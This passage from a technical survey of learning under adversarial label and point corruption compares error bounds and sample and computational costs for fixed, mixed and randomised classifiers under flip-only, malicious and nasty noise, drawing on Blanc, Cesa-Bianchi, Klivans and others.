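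A learner that knows η can have both advantages. Caramanis and Mannor suggest that their framework extends to classifiers outside the class but do not work this out. For the flip-only adversary, the extension is another linear program. The feasible classifiers divide the space into cells, and each classifier gives a single label throughout a cell. The learner chooses a probability of + for each cell to minimise its largest error against any feasible classifier. One candidate solution is the copying rule averaged over each cell, whose error against a feasible classifier is the share of labels that the classifier contradicts. The optimum is therefore never above η, and in the threshold example it is 5%.

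Experiments on a related problem suggest that a wrong guess about the noise level often does little harm. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tests methods for estimating an average when 20% of the data are corrupt, with the assumed level set anywhere from 1% to 46%. For most methods that use this setting, performance stays almost the same across the range. The exception, PGD, gets worse when the assumed level is too low.

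### What the learner gives up

The error guarantee of η holds on average over the learner's random choices. If the learner makes a fresh choice every time, it may give different labels to identical objects, such as two copies of an email. When no point is heavy, the learner can avoid this by recording one toss for each point, as described earlier. Replacing each probability with the more likely label also gives consistent answers, but can raise the error back to 2η.

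Blanc argues that probabilities are more informative than fixed predictions in a noisy environment, citing weather forecasting as an example. The comparison is limited when an adversary chooses the noise, because a forecaster's 70% is meant to describe the chance of rain, while the copying rule's 70% describes the observed labels. If the adversary has flipped every label in a region, the rule always gives the wrong label there, so its probabilities don't measure how likely a label is to be correct.

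The output may also lack the form that made the class attractive. A majority vote of straight lines can have a boundary with corners, and a mixture of many such votes is harder to inspect than one line.

How much the learner gains by stepping outside the class depends on the class. For thresholds on a line with + on the right, it gains nothing, because a majority vote of an odd number of thresholds is the middle threshold. The votes in Blanc's algorithm are then thresholds themselves, and a mixture of thresholds can guarantee η.

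## What is the smallest possible error when points are corrupted too?

When the adversary can only flip labels, a randomised classifier can guarantee an error equal to the noise level, η, by copying the labels it sees. When the adversary can also plant or move points, the smallest possible error depends on how the corrupted examples are chosen and whether the learner knows the location distribution. Under malicious noise, where they are chosen at random, it is ½ · η/(1 − η), or 5.6% at a noise level of 10%. Under nasty noise, where the adversary chooses them, it is 3η/2 (15%) if the learner does not know the location distribution and η (10%) if it does. Blanc showed in 2026 how to reach all three values without an enormous sample.

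### Malicious noise and the 6/7 result

The lower bound for randomised classifiers under malicious noise uses the same example as the bound of η/(1 − η) for fixed classifiers. The adversary makes both labels equally common at a point of mass η/(1 − η). Any randomised prediction at that point is wrong at least half the time under one of the two possible rules, so the worst-case error is at least half the point's mass, or η/(2(1 − η)).

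*Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) proved this limit and studied how close a learner can get to it. If the sample is larger than the number of possible points, a learner can approach the limit by memorising labels and adding a probabilistic construction. Samples that large are rarely available, because thirty yes/no features already allow about a billion different points. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, the paper's strategy achieves an error of 6/7 of η/(1 − η). At a noise level of 10%, that is 9.5%, compared with 11.1% for a fixed classifier and a lower limit of 5.6%.

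Their learner also had to solve a hard combinatorial problem, and Blanc sees no efficient way to run it, even with a fast program for finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked whether a sample of reasonable size would be enough to reach the limit, and the question stayed open until 2026.

### How often to predict the minority label

With unlimited data, the learner can treat each point separately. Suppose that at a point x, a mass b of the observed examples has the more common label and a mass w has the less common one. The examples with the correct label are clean and the adversary planted the rest, which have mass w if the more common label is correct and mass b otherwise.

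A rule works in both cases if, at each point x, the clean examples it mislabels amount to at most half of the planted ones. Summed over all points, the mislabelled clean examples then make up at most η/2 of the data. Clean examples make up 1 − η of the data, so the error is at most ½ · η/(1 − η), which matches the lower limit.

Predicting the less common label with probability w/(2b) meets this requirement:

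- If the common label is correct, the learner mislabels b · w/(2b) = w/2 of the clean mass, exactly half of what the adversary planted.
- If the less common label is correct, the learner mislabels w(1 − w/(2b)), which is below the permitted b/2 by (b − w)²/(2b).

The adversary could also plant some correctly labeled examples, but this would waste its budget because it leaves fewer clean examples for the learner to mislabel.

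If 100 examples lie at one point, 70 labelled + and 30 labelled −, the rule predicts − with probability 30/140, or 21.4%. If + is correct, the learner mislabels 15 of the 70 clean examples on average, which is exactly the limit of half the 30 planted ones. If − is correct, it mislabels 23.6 of the 30 clean examples on average, below the limit of 35. The copying rule would predict − with probability 30% and, if + is correct, mislabel 21 clean examples on average, above the limit of 15.

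Any probability of the minority label from max(0, 1 − b/(2w)) to w/(2b) also satisfies the same two conditions.

| Observed split | Copying rule | Lowest allowed probability | Highest allowed probability, w/(2b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55 to 45 | 45% | 38.9% | 40.9% |
| 60 to 40 | 40% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 70 to 30 | 30% | 0% | 21.4% |
| 90 to 10 | 10% | 0% | 5.6% |

Where one label is at least twice as common as the other, the learner can always predict the more common one. It needs to randomise only where the split is closer.

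The copying rule predicts the minority label too often because it guards against flipped labels. If an adversary has flipped b labels at x, the point's clean mass is b + w, and predicting the wrong majority label causes a large error. The same mistake causes less error if the adversary has planted b examples, because the clean mass is then only w.

### From single points to a finite sample

Code the labels as +1 and −1, and let t be the average observed label at x. A split of 70 to 30 in favour of + gives t = 0.4. The minority-label rule turns t into an average prediction of

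g(t) = 2t/(1 + |t|),

which is 0.57 for this split. In this notation, the range of allowed probabilities becomes a condition that Blanc places on g:

2t/(1 + t) ≤ g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

The minority-label rule equals the lower limit when t is positive and the upper limit when t is negative.

In a finite sample most points occur only once, so the learner has to use what it knows about the class. Blanc replaces the requirement for each point with one for each classifier c in the class. Write h̄(x) for the learner's average prediction at x, and define

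loss(c) = average over the sample of 2c(x)y − h̄(x)(c(x) + y).

An example that contradicts c contributes −2 to this average. An example that matches c contributes four times the probability that the learner mislabels it. The loss is therefore zero or less exactly when the matching examples that the learner mislabels amount to at most half of the contradicting ones.

If this holds for every c in the class, it holds for the true rule. Only planted examples contradict the true rule, so the clean examples that the learner mislabels have a total mass of at most η/2, as before. The learner does not need to know η or which examples are clean.

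The loss is linear in h̄, so the loss of a mixture is the average of the losses of its parts, and the minimax theorem applies. Suppose that an opponent announces odds over the classifiers in the class, and let t now be the average of c(x) under those odds. If the learner replies with h̄(x) = g(t), its expected loss on an example with label y is

2ty − g(t)(t + y).

For y = +1 this is at most zero when g(t) ≥ 2t/(1 + t), and for y = −1 when g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t). This is the same condition as before because the loss is symmetric in c(x) and y, but t is now an average of classifiers instead of observed labels. The learner therefore has a good reply to any distribution over classifiers, so some mixture of such replies is good against every c.

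The reply must also be simple enough for results on the sample to carry over to fresh points, so Blanc builds it from majority votes. With probability 16/19 the learner draws seven classifiers with the given odds and takes their majority vote, and with probability 3/19 it draws one classifier and uses that. The two limits on g touch at t = 0, where both have slope 2, so g must have slope 2 there too. A majority of five has a slope of 1.875, which is too small, and a majority of seven has a slope of 2.19, which is too large. Mixing in a single draw, which has a slope of 1, brings the overall slope down to exactly 2.

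To find suitable odds, the learner uses the same loop as for flipped labels, but responds to the current weights with h̄ = g(t) and searches for the classifier with the largest loss as defined here. The search gives each example weight 2 − h̄(x)y, so an example the learner always mislabels counts three times as much as one it always labels correctly. In round n, the learner moves a share 2/(n + 2) of the total weight to the classifier it finds.

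The minimax theorem guarantees only that a mixture of replies to several different sets of odds will work. The loop gives a stronger result, a single set of odds whose reply is good against every classifier. Blanc proves this through the link to the Frank–Wolfe method by showing that when the method can make little further progress, no classifier in the class can have a large loss.

### Nasty noise when the location distribution is unknown

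The same learner achieves an error of 3η/2 under nasty noise. The adversary now picks which clean examples to remove, but the remaining clean examples still match the true rule, and at most a fraction η of the sample contradicts it. The learner therefore mislabels remaining clean examples with a mass of at most η/2. The sample contains no information about the removed examples, so the learner may mislabel all of them, which adds η. For the minimum-disagreement rule, the same calculation gives η on the remaining clean examples and η on the removed ones, so randomising halves only the first part.

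The general conversion by Blanc and colleagues turns an error of τ under malicious noise into about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Applied to the 6/7 result, it gives the same figure of 13η/7, or 18.6% at a noise level of 10%. Blanc and colleagues asked whether randomised classifiers could reduce the error that the conversion adds. If the removed examples added only η/2, the total would be η, matching the lower bound that Bshouty and colleagues proved in 2002. Blanc shows that no such reduction is possible in general.

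The proof needs a class that can label some set of d points in every possible way, which means a VC dimension of at least d. One of these points is ambiguous, because the adversary makes its observed labels evenly split. Another is hidden, because the adversary removes nearly all of its examples and leaves a few with the wrong label. The learner can see which point is ambiguous but cannot find the hidden one. With d = 103 and η = 10%, the masses are:

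| Point | Clean mass | Observed mass | Observed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous point | 9.2% | 18.4% | Half +, half − |
| Hidden point | 10% | 0.8% | All wrong |
| Each of the 101 other points | 0.8% | 0.8% | All correct |

The adversary uses its whole corruption budget on the hidden point's examples. It mislabels 0.8 percentage points of them without moving them. It moves the other 9.2 to the ambiguous point and gives them wrong labels to cancel the correct ones there.

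The learner then sees 102 points that look alike, each with one consistent label. Even if it knows how the adversary works, it can only tell that one of the 102 has the wrong label and a much larger true mass than it appears. Its best choice is to trust all 102 labels. Reversing the label of one point would have a 1 in 102 chance of correcting an error of 10%, and would otherwise add an error of 0.8%. Trusting the labels gives an error of 10%, since the hidden point's label is wrong. At the ambiguous point, both labels are equally likely to be correct, so any prediction adds an expected error of half of 9.2%, or 4.6%, for a total of 14.6%.

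As d grows, the hidden point becomes harder to find and the total approaches η + η/2 = 3η/2. The gap from 3η/2 is of order 1/d, so the bound is weak for classes of small VC dimension. With only two feasible classifiers, for example, the mixture of Caramanis and Mannor has a worst-case error of (m₁ + η)(m₂ + η)/(m₁ + m₂ + 2η) even when points can move, where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of observed labels that support each classifier in the region where the two disagree. Neither mass exceeds η, so this error is at most η.

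The argument also holds only when η is at most about 1/3, because trusting the observed labels is best only while the hidden point's mass, η, is smaller than the total mass of the ordinary points, about 1 − 2η. At η = 1/3 the bound 3η/2 reaches 50% error, which a learner can always achieve by guessing each label with a fair coin. This adversary chooses the corrupted distribution in advance, so the bound holds for the move-and-flip adversary as well as for nasty noise.

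### What a clean unlabelled sample is worth

A learner that knew the location distribution would find the hidden point, because it should hold 10% of the data but holds only 0.8%. The learner still would not know whether the few labels left there are right, but it could hedge its prediction there. Blanc proves that a learner with this knowledge can always achieve error η, which matches the lower bound of Bshouty and colleagues.

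*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the learner cannot require the same small error against every candidate for the true rule. If the class contains a rule and its opposite, no classifier is accurate against both. The learner instead allows a larger error against candidates that would have required more corruption to produce the data. For flipped labels, the amount of corruption is the share of labels that the candidate contradicts, and the resulting requirement is multiaccuracy.

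When points can move, counting contradicted labels is not enough to measure the corruption. In the example with thresholds at 0 and 1, suppose the adversary moves every point between 0 and 1 to between 1 and 5 without changing any labels. Neither threshold then contradicts any label, so a bound based only on contradicted labels would require the learner to make no error against either, which is impossible. The corruption shows in the points' positions, because the interval from 1 to 5 should hold 40% of the points but holds 50%. The adversary must therefore have altered at least 10% of the data, whichever threshold is true.

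Blanc combines the two kinds of evidence. For a candidate c and a region A, let

η(c, A) = (share of observed examples that contradict c or lie in A) − (true mass of A).

If c is the true rule, no clean example contradicts it, so the two terms are equal on clean data. If the adversary alters a fraction η of the data, the first term rises by at most η, so η(c, A) is at most η, apart from sampling error. For each candidate c, the learner uses the region A that gives the largest η(c, A), and is allowed that much error if c is true.

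In the example with 103 points, the best region is the ambiguous point alone. Examples at that point have a mass of 18.4%, and examples elsewhere that contradict the true rule have a mass of 0.8%. Subtracting the ambiguous point's true mass of 9.2% from their sum gives the true rule an allowance of 10%. A rival rule that matches the observed label at the hidden point contradicts no examples outside the ambiguous point, so its allowance is 18.4% − 9.2% = 9.2%. The learner tosses a fair coin at the ambiguous point, which adds 4.6% to its error under either rule. At the hidden point, it predicts the observed label with probability 54%. Its total error is 4.6% + 5.4% = 10% if the true rule holds and 4.6% + 4.6% = 9.2% if the rival does. Both errors equal their allowances, and knowing the location distribution lowers the error from 14.6% to 10%.

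Another minimax argument shows that the learner can stay within all the allowances at once. An opponent announces a probability distribution over the candidates, and the learner predicts the more popular label at each point. Let s be the probability that a candidate drawn from this distribution gives x its more popular label, so the learner errs at x with probability 1 − s. Blanc uses a different random region A for each candidate. If the candidate gives x the more popular label, A contains x with probability 1 − 1/(2s). Otherwise, A does not contain x.

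Averaged over the odds, x belongs to A with probability s − ½. If an observed example at x has the popular label, a candidate contradicts it with probability 1 − s, and the candidate matches it while x lies in A with probability s − ½. These probabilities add up to ½. If the example has the unpopular label, a candidate contradicts it with probability s, which is at least ½. So the first term of η(c, A) is at least ½ on average, wherever the observed points lie. The second term is, on average, the mean of s − ½ over the true location distribution. Subtracting it from the first term leaves at least the mean of 1 − s, which is the learner's error.

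The constant ½ matters because the adversary may have moved the observed points far from the true ones. The proof compares each distribution with this constant, so it does not need to compare the two distributions directly.

The learner uses the location distribution only to compute two kinds of averages, the true masses of regions and the masses on which its predictions differ from those of each candidate. Blanc notes that a clean sample of unlabelled points is enough to estimate these. The sample must come from a source the adversary cannot alter, so the learner cannot just remove the labels from the training data, where the adversary may have moved the points. Unlabelled data are useful here because they are trustworthy, whereas in semi-supervised learning people usually collect them because they are cheaper than labelled data.

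Blanc proves that a suitable classifier exists but finds it only by brute-force search. Klivans and colleagues assume an independent unlabelled sample and reach the same error with an algorithm that needs only a program for minimising disagreements.

Clean unlabelled data do not improve the worst-case guarantee under malicious noise. In the example that establishes the limit of ½ · η/(1 − η), the points have the same distribution whichever rule is true, so knowing that distribution does not help the learner tell the rules apart.

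### Why no single learner is best under every model

Among fixed classifiers, the minimum-disagreement rule is optimal under all of these noise models. Blanc proves that no randomised learner is optimal under all of them, using two rules that differ at a single point. Suppose that 20% of the observed data lie at this point with label +, 10% lie there with label −, and the rest lie at a point where the rules agree.

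These data could come from malicious noise at a level of 10%, where + is correct and the adversary planted every −. To meet the malicious-noise bound, the learner must then predict − at this point with probability at most w/(2b) = ¼. The data could also come from a flip-only adversary at a noise level of 20%, where − is correct and the adversary flipped two thirds of the point's labels. To keep its error within 20%, the learner must then predict + with probability at most ⅔, and so − with probability at least ⅓. The learner cannot meet both requirements, even with more data.

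The two cases have different noise levels, so a learner given η could distinguish them. The conflict applies to learners that, like Blanc's, do not use η and must meet the bound at every noise level.

Choosing the wrong model can increase the error only slightly. In this example, a learner that meets the malicious-noise bound predicts + with probability at least ¾. If an adversary has flipped the labels, the learner's error is at least ¾ of 30%, or 22.5%, which is 9η/8. With unlimited data, the minority-label rule's error against flips is at most 9η/8. If the adversary flips the b labels that form the majority at a point, the error there is (b + w)(1 − w/(2b)). The ratio of this error to b is largest when b = 2w, where it equals 9/8. At a noise level of 10%, the rule's worst-case error against flips is 11.25%, compared with an optimum of 10%.

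For a finite sample, Blanc's malicious-noise learner has an error guarantee of 3η/2 under both nasty noise and flipped labels. One can therefore improve on the minimum-disagreement rule in every case without knowing which kind of corruption is present.

### The errors side by side

Mixtures of classifiers from the class again do worse than unrestricted randomised classifiers. For malicious noise, Blanc reuses the class in which each of k classifiers labels a different one of k points +, with η = 1/k. The true + point now has zero probability under the clean distribution, and the adversary inserts it with the label − as often as each of the other points appears. The learner again sees only − labels. If the true classifier is the one it gives the least weight, its expected error is at least η. A learner not restricted to the class could label every point − and make no error.

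A mixture of classifiers can always achieve an error of at most η under malicious noise. As in the proof for flipped labels, an opponent draws the true rule from the feasible classifiers, and the learner independently draws its own classifier from the same distribution. If a drawn classifier contradicts a given observed label with probability m, then with probability m(1 − m) the true rule matches the label and the learner's classifier does not. The average of m is at most η, so the average of m(1 − m) is at most η(1 − η) for η up to one half. Dividing by the clean share of the data, 1 − η, gives an error of at most η. By the minimax theorem, a single mixture achieves this bound against every feasible rule.

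Under nasty noise, the same mixture's mistakes on the surviving examples contribute at most η(1 − η) to the error, and the removed examples add at most η. The total is at most η(2 − η), or 19% at a noise level of 10%. The lower bound for flipped labels, 2η(1 − η), still applies and gives 18%. A learner that knows the location distribution can achieve 18%. Blanc's argument with the regions A shows that the less popular label has an average probability of at most η over the true distribution, and the calculation for flipped labels then applies unchanged.

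The table gives the smallest error that a learner with unlimited data can guarantee for every class at η = 10%. One entry gives a pair of bounds instead of an exact value.

| Noise model | One fixed classifier | Mixture of classifiers in the class | Any randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels only | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| Malicious noise | 11.1% | 10% | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, location distribution known | 20% | 18% | 10% |
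| Nasty noise, location distribution unknown | 20% | Between 18% and 19% (bounds only) | 15% |

The 15% figure is the limit for classes of large VC dimension. A particular class or location distribution may allow a lower error than the table shows.

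## How much data and computing time do these guarantees need?

The error values in the previous section assume unlimited data and computing time. The number of examples a learner needs grows rapidly as the noise level approaches the highest one it can tolerate. Computing time is often the bigger obstacle. Even for some very simple classes of classifiers, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels unless P = NP. The efficient learners that come close to the best possible noise tolerance need assumptions about how the points are distributed.

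### Samples near the tolerable limit

Under malicious noise, no fixed classifier can guarantee a target error ε once the noise level reaches ε/(1 + ε). Let Δ be the distance between η and this limit. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that for any class of VC dimension d, a learner needs at least on the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, up to logarithmic factors.

The heavy-point example shows where the first term comes from. Suppose the disputed point v has mass ε and the adversary places all its examples there with the wrong label. Correct labels then have mass (1 − η)ε and wrong ones have mass η, so the correct labels lead by (1 + ε)Δ. In a sample of m examples, the average lead is about Δm. About 2εm of the examples fall on v, so chance shifts the lead by about √(2εm). The learner can rely on the majority label only when Δm is larger than √(2εm), which takes about 2ε/Δ² examples.

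For the second term, suppose the adversary chooses a point with slightly less probability and splits its labels evenly. If the learner guesses that point's label wrong, only about Δ of its permitted error remains. It must then learn the rest of the rule to within Δ, which takes about d/Δ examples for a class of VC dimension d, even if none are corrupted.

The minimum-disagreement rule can need far more, on the order of dε/Δ² examples. One reason is that if the disputed mass is spread over d equally heavy points, some of them will by chance have too few clean examples. An adversary can wait to see which points these are and plant its wrong labels there. For a target error of 10% and d = 50, the formulas give the following sizes, ignoring constants and logarithms:

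| Noise level | Distance Δ from the limit | Lower bound for any learner | Minimum-disagreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1 points | 560 | 600 |
| 8.1% | 1 point | 6,000 | 50,000 |
| 9.0% | 0.1 points | 150,000 | 5 million |

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that nearly match the lower bound for both the class of all subsets of d points and the class of all unions of at most d intervals on a line. A lower bound that holds for every class therefore cannot be much higher.

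A randomised classifier can tolerate a noise rate of up to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 16.7% for a target error ε of 10%. The required sample size again grows as dε/Δ² near the limit, where Δ is now the distance between the noise rate and this higher limit.

### How many examples Blanc's learners need

Blanc states the sample sizes in terms of the excess error, here called β, the amount by which the guaranteed error exceeds the smallest possible error. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. These sample sizes are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work. They grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

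| Noise model | Guaranteed error | Sufficient sample | Guarantee with only d/β examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ½ · η/(1 − η) + β | d/β² | 0.51 · η/(1 − η) + β |
| Nasty noise, location distribution unknown | 3η/2 + β | d/β² | 1.51η + β |
| Nasty noise, location distribution known | η + β | d/β² | None given |
| Flipped labels only | η + β | d/β⁴ | 1.01η + β |

The guarantee for flipped labels requires the largest sample because its learner uses votes among more classifiers, even though a nasty adversary can do everything a label-flipping one can. Against malicious noise, the learner mixes votes among seven classifiers, and such votes have a VC dimension of order d. Against flipped labels, the votes involve about 1/β² classifiers, which raises the VC dimension to about d/β². Blanc's learner for a known location distribution uses equally large votes. If it has to estimate that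 distribution from clean unlabelled points, it needs about d/β⁴ of them.

The last column relies on a general fact about sampling. Checking that an error rate is at most p + β takes about 1/β² examples, but checking that it is at most (1 + α)p + β takes only about 1/(β(α + β)). Accepting a small relative loss α therefore saves data. In full, the sample sizes are d/(β(α + β)) for malicious noise and d/(β(α + β)³) for flipped labels. For η = 10% and β = 1%, they are:

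| α | Malicious noise: error | Examples, as a multiple of d | Flipped labels: error | Examples, as a multiple of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 10,000 | 11% | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 5,000 | 11.1% | 12.5 million |
| 0.1 | 7.7% | 900 | 12% | 75,000 |

At this excess, the version with 1.01η still needs millions of examples, because the constant hidden in "d/β" is about 1/α³. A larger α reduces the sample to a manageable size. A learner with α = 0 and β = 2% would also guarantee an error of 12% against flipped labels, but it would need 6.25 million examples for each unit of d instead of 75,000.

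For malicious noise, setting α to about β/η reduces the required sample size to about dη/β², up to a logarithmic factor. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found the same quadratic growth in 1/β for randomised classifiers, but Blanc's learner achieves it for every class of finite VC dimension.

### Programs that list the classifiers

Caramanis and Mannor find the learner's mixture with linear programs that list every feasible classifier. If the adversary can only flip labels, the program has one main constraint per feasible classifier. If it can also move points, the program needs a variable for each pairing of a feasible classifier with a set of the others, because each such set has its own cell. Twenty feasible classifiers require about ten million variables. They acknowledge that their program is exponential in the size of the feasible set, and suggest sampling the constraints or pruning the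 set.

Many of the cells may be empty, and the program can leave those out. For example, twenty straight lines divide the plane into at most 211 regions. A long list of classifiers is harder to avoid. With 30 yes/no features there are about a billion monotone conjunctions, which are rules that label an object + if it has every feature in some fixed set. If a large share of these were feasible, even the program for flipped labels would be impractical, so a practical learner has to search such a class without listing it.

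### Why minimum disagreement is hard

Angluin and Laird proved that finding the monotone conjunction with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard. Diochnos presents the proof, which turns the NP-hard problem of finding a graph's smallest vertex cover into a set of training data. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge.

Given a graph with n vertices, use one feature for each vertex and build the data as follows:

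- For each vertex, add one example labelled + that has every feature except that vertex's.
- For each edge, add n + 1 copies of an example labelled − that has every feature except those of the edge's two ends.

A conjunction contradicts exactly one + example for each feature it requires. It labels an edge's example − only if it requires the feature of at least one end. If it requires neither, it contradicts all n + 1 copies of that example, which is more than the n examples it would contradict by requiring every feature. A best conjunction therefore requires a smallest set of features that covers every edge. For a square with corners 1 to 4, the data consist of four + examples and twenty − examples, and one best conjunction requires features 1 and 3 and contradicts two examples. A fast program for minimum disagreement would thus also find smallest vertex covers quickly, which is impossible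 unless P = NP.

Other classes are easy to learn, such as rules that depend only on how many features an object has. The learner only needs to count the labels for each number of features, which takes one pass through the data.

A class can be learnable even when minimizing disagreements with the sample is computationally hard. Diochnos notes that when labels flip at random, a learner can find a good conjunction by looking at features one at a time. It uses statistics from a large sample to identify features that are often missing from truly positive objects, and leaves them out of the rule. This takes little computation, but it relies on the noise being random.

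Servedio distinguishes hardness results that apply only to learners with a particular form of output from those that apply to every learner. The first type usually assumes only that P ≠ NP, while the second needs stronger assumptions, often from cryptography. The vertex-cover proof applies only to learners that must output the best monotone conjunction. Allowing a somewhat richer output may not help. Diochnos also cites a proof that learning conjunctions from arbitrarily corrupted labels is NP-hard even if the learner may output a half-space, a rule that labels one side of a flat boundary + and the other −.

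### What a minimum-disagreement program makes possible

Theorists often set aside the hard search by assuming an oracle, a program that returns the classifier with the fewest disagreements on any data it receives. With such an oracle, Blanc's learner for malicious noise runs in polynomial time and makes on the order of 1/β calls. The constant in the proof is in the hundreds, so for an excess β of 1% the proven upper bound is tens of thousands of calls. The same learner handles nasty noise when the location distribution is unknown. The learner for flipped labels makes on the order of 1/β² calls, or 1/β if it accepts a fixed relative loss α.

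Each oracle call needs weighted examples, which an ordinary oracle can handle by resampling. The randomised learners are therefore no harder to run than the minimum-disagreement rule they improve on, apart from the number of calls. For monotone conjunctions, however, no efficient oracle exists unless P = NP.

### Is nasty noise harder to handle efficiently?

With unlimited computing time, the minimum-disagreement rule keeps the error proportional to η under both malicious and nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues found that, for polynomial-time learners, this similarity between the two kinds of noise depends on whether the learner must work for every location distribution.

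If it must, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. The conversion described earlier turns an efficient learner for malicious noise with error τ into an efficient learner for nasty noise with error at most 1.01(τ(1 − η) + η).

The conversion also extends older methods to nasty noise. A learner that needs m clean examples is safe at noise levels far below 1/m, because its sample probably contains no corrupted examples. Kearns and Li raised the tolerable level of malicious noise to the order of (log m)/m. At a level of (ln m)/m, a sample of m examples is entirely clean with probability about 1/m, so the learner can try many samples and test the results. For m = 1,000, this raises the tolerable level from about 0.1% to 0.7%, ignoring constants. Blanc and colleagues show that similar levels of nasty noise can be tolerated.

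The usual way to reduce the probability of failure, δ, is to split the data, train one classifier on each part, and use a final part to select the best. A nasty adversary can defeat this because it sees all the parts before choosing its corruptions, so the parts are no longer independent. In their proof, Blanc and colleagues give a different procedure, which makes the candidate classifiers' average error about as reliable as if the classifiers were independent. The data and running time needed still grow only with log(1/δ).

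The outcome is very different when the distribution is fixed and known. For uniformly distributed points and any ratio r, however large, there is a class that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some level η, but no efficient learner can reach even 51% accuracy on it under nasty noise at level η/r. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography relies on this assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

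In the constructed class, the labels in one part of the space encode a long codeword, with many points repeating each bit. The labels elsewhere come from a pseudorandom function whose key depends on the codeword, and its outputs look random to any efficient learner without the key. Every codeword has few 1s, so a nasty adversary can change them all to 0s by corrupting few examples. An efficient learner then sees only 0s in the first part, whatever the codeword was, and can't predict the labels elsewhere.

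A malicious adversary can add examples with the opposite label for a bit but cannot remove the clean ones, so the same point appears with both labels. The learner then knows that at least one of the two examples is corrupt, and it can treat the bit as missing instead of trusting a wrong value. Even when many bits are missing, the learner can use the code to narrow the codeword to a short list and the labels elsewhere to pick the right candidate.

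This is consistent with the equivalence result, because a learner that had to work for every distribution could not learn this class even from clean data. Some distributions never produce the points that reveal the codeword.

Many algorithms ignore contradictory pairs, meaning that adding the same point once with each label does not change their output. The minimum-disagreement rule does this because each pair adds exactly one disagreement to every classifier's count. For efficient algorithms of this type, Blanc and colleagues prove that tolerance to malicious noise at level η implies tolerance to nasty noise at level cη for any constant c < 1/2, even for a fixed distribution.

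The factor of two arises because a malicious adversary can imitate each replacement by a nasty adversary by adding two examples. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces 50 of 1,000 examples. A malicious adversary can instead add 100 examples to the 1,000 clean ones. Fifty contradict the examples that the nasty adversary would have removed, and the other 50 are the replacements. Once the contradictory pairs cancel, the two datasets are the same. If one-way functions exist, the factor cannot be improved.

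Contradictory pairs affect Blanc's randomised learners, because an extra pair changes how evenly the labels at a point are split. Blanc and colleagues designed their class to separate the two kinds of noise, so it remains open whether using such pairs helps on any natural class.

### Efficient learners for half-spaces

Efficient algorithms for learning half-spaces can tolerate substantial noise if the points have a well-behaved distribution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, consider such assumptions unavoidable and cite two hardness results. The first, from 2006, shows that if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a half-space that fits noticeably more than half of the labels, even when some half-space fits nearly all of them. The second, by Daniely (2016), also applies to learners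 whose output need not be a half-space. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can certify that a random system of parity equations is far from solvable.

Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, traces progress on learning half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin under malicious noise. Here d is both the number of dimensions and the VC dimension of the class, and ε is the target error.

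| Year | Location distribution | Noise level tolerated, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Any | ε/d |
| 2005 | Uniform on a sphere | ε/d^(1/4) |
| 2009 | Uniform on a sphere | ε²/log(d/ε) |
| 2009 | Isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(d/ε) |
| 2017 | Isotropic log-concave | ε |

A distribution, such as the standard normal, is isotropic log-concave if it has mean zero, unit variance in every direction, and a density whose logarithm is concave. Since no learner that outputs a fixed classifier can tolerate a corruption rate above ε/(1 + ε), the 2017 algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues is optimal up to a constant factor. Its original analysis required about d³ examples. Shen shows that d/ε are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

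The algorithm works in about log(1/ε) phases. In each phase, it keeps only the points in a narrow band around its current boundary, where small changes to the boundary matter most. It then reduces the weight of suspicious points until the variance in every direction close to the boundary's perpendicular is no higher than in a clean sample. The phase ends by adjusting the boundary to minimise hinge loss, a convex function that stands in for the number of mistakes and can be minimised quickly. Points planted far out could distort this loss, but they also inflate the variance, so the reweighting limits their effect.

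Shen extends the result to nasty noise by changing the model so that the learner may request new data in each phase and the adversary corrupts each batch separately. In the standard model, the adversary sees all the data at once, so the result does not directly apply.

Klivans and colleagues use the standard model and achieve an error of 2η plus a chosen excess, the best possible guarantee for fixed classifiers. Their method assumes a known distribution and applies to any class whose rules low-degree polynomials can approximate. If the adversary can only flip labels, a known method fits the polynomial with the smallest average absolute error and uses its sign as the prediction. Moved points can ruin this fit, because a polynomial may take enormous values far from the origin and a single planted point there can dominate the average.

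The algorithm therefore filters the data first. It repeatedly searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average on the sample is much larger than its average under the known distribution, and removes the points where that polynomial is largest. A good approximation to the true rule has values near +1 or −1 on clean data, so its square is close to 1 on average. After filtering, the average square is also close to 1 on the remaining sample, so planted points where the approximation takes extreme values can no longer add much to the error.

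For normally distributed points and an excess of 10%, learning intersections of k half-spaces takes time d^O(log k), the same bound as for flipped labels. That excess is large, because at a noise level of 10% it allows an error of 30%. Shen's running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but the constant relating the noise level to the error is unspecified. Neither method reaches the error of η that a randomised classifier can guarantee when the location distribution is known.

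Klivans and colleagues also let the adversary add as many examples as there are clean ones, without removing any. The guaranteed error is then twice the share of the whole dataset that the best classifier contradicts, plus the excess, so it is useful only if some classifier fits most of the data, including the added examples. In this setting, learning intersections of k half-spaces takes time d^O(k⁶). For monotone functions, whose label never changes from + to − when an object gains a feature, the number of examples must grow exponentially with the number of features d. This lower bound is on data alone, so it needs no assumption about computational hardness.

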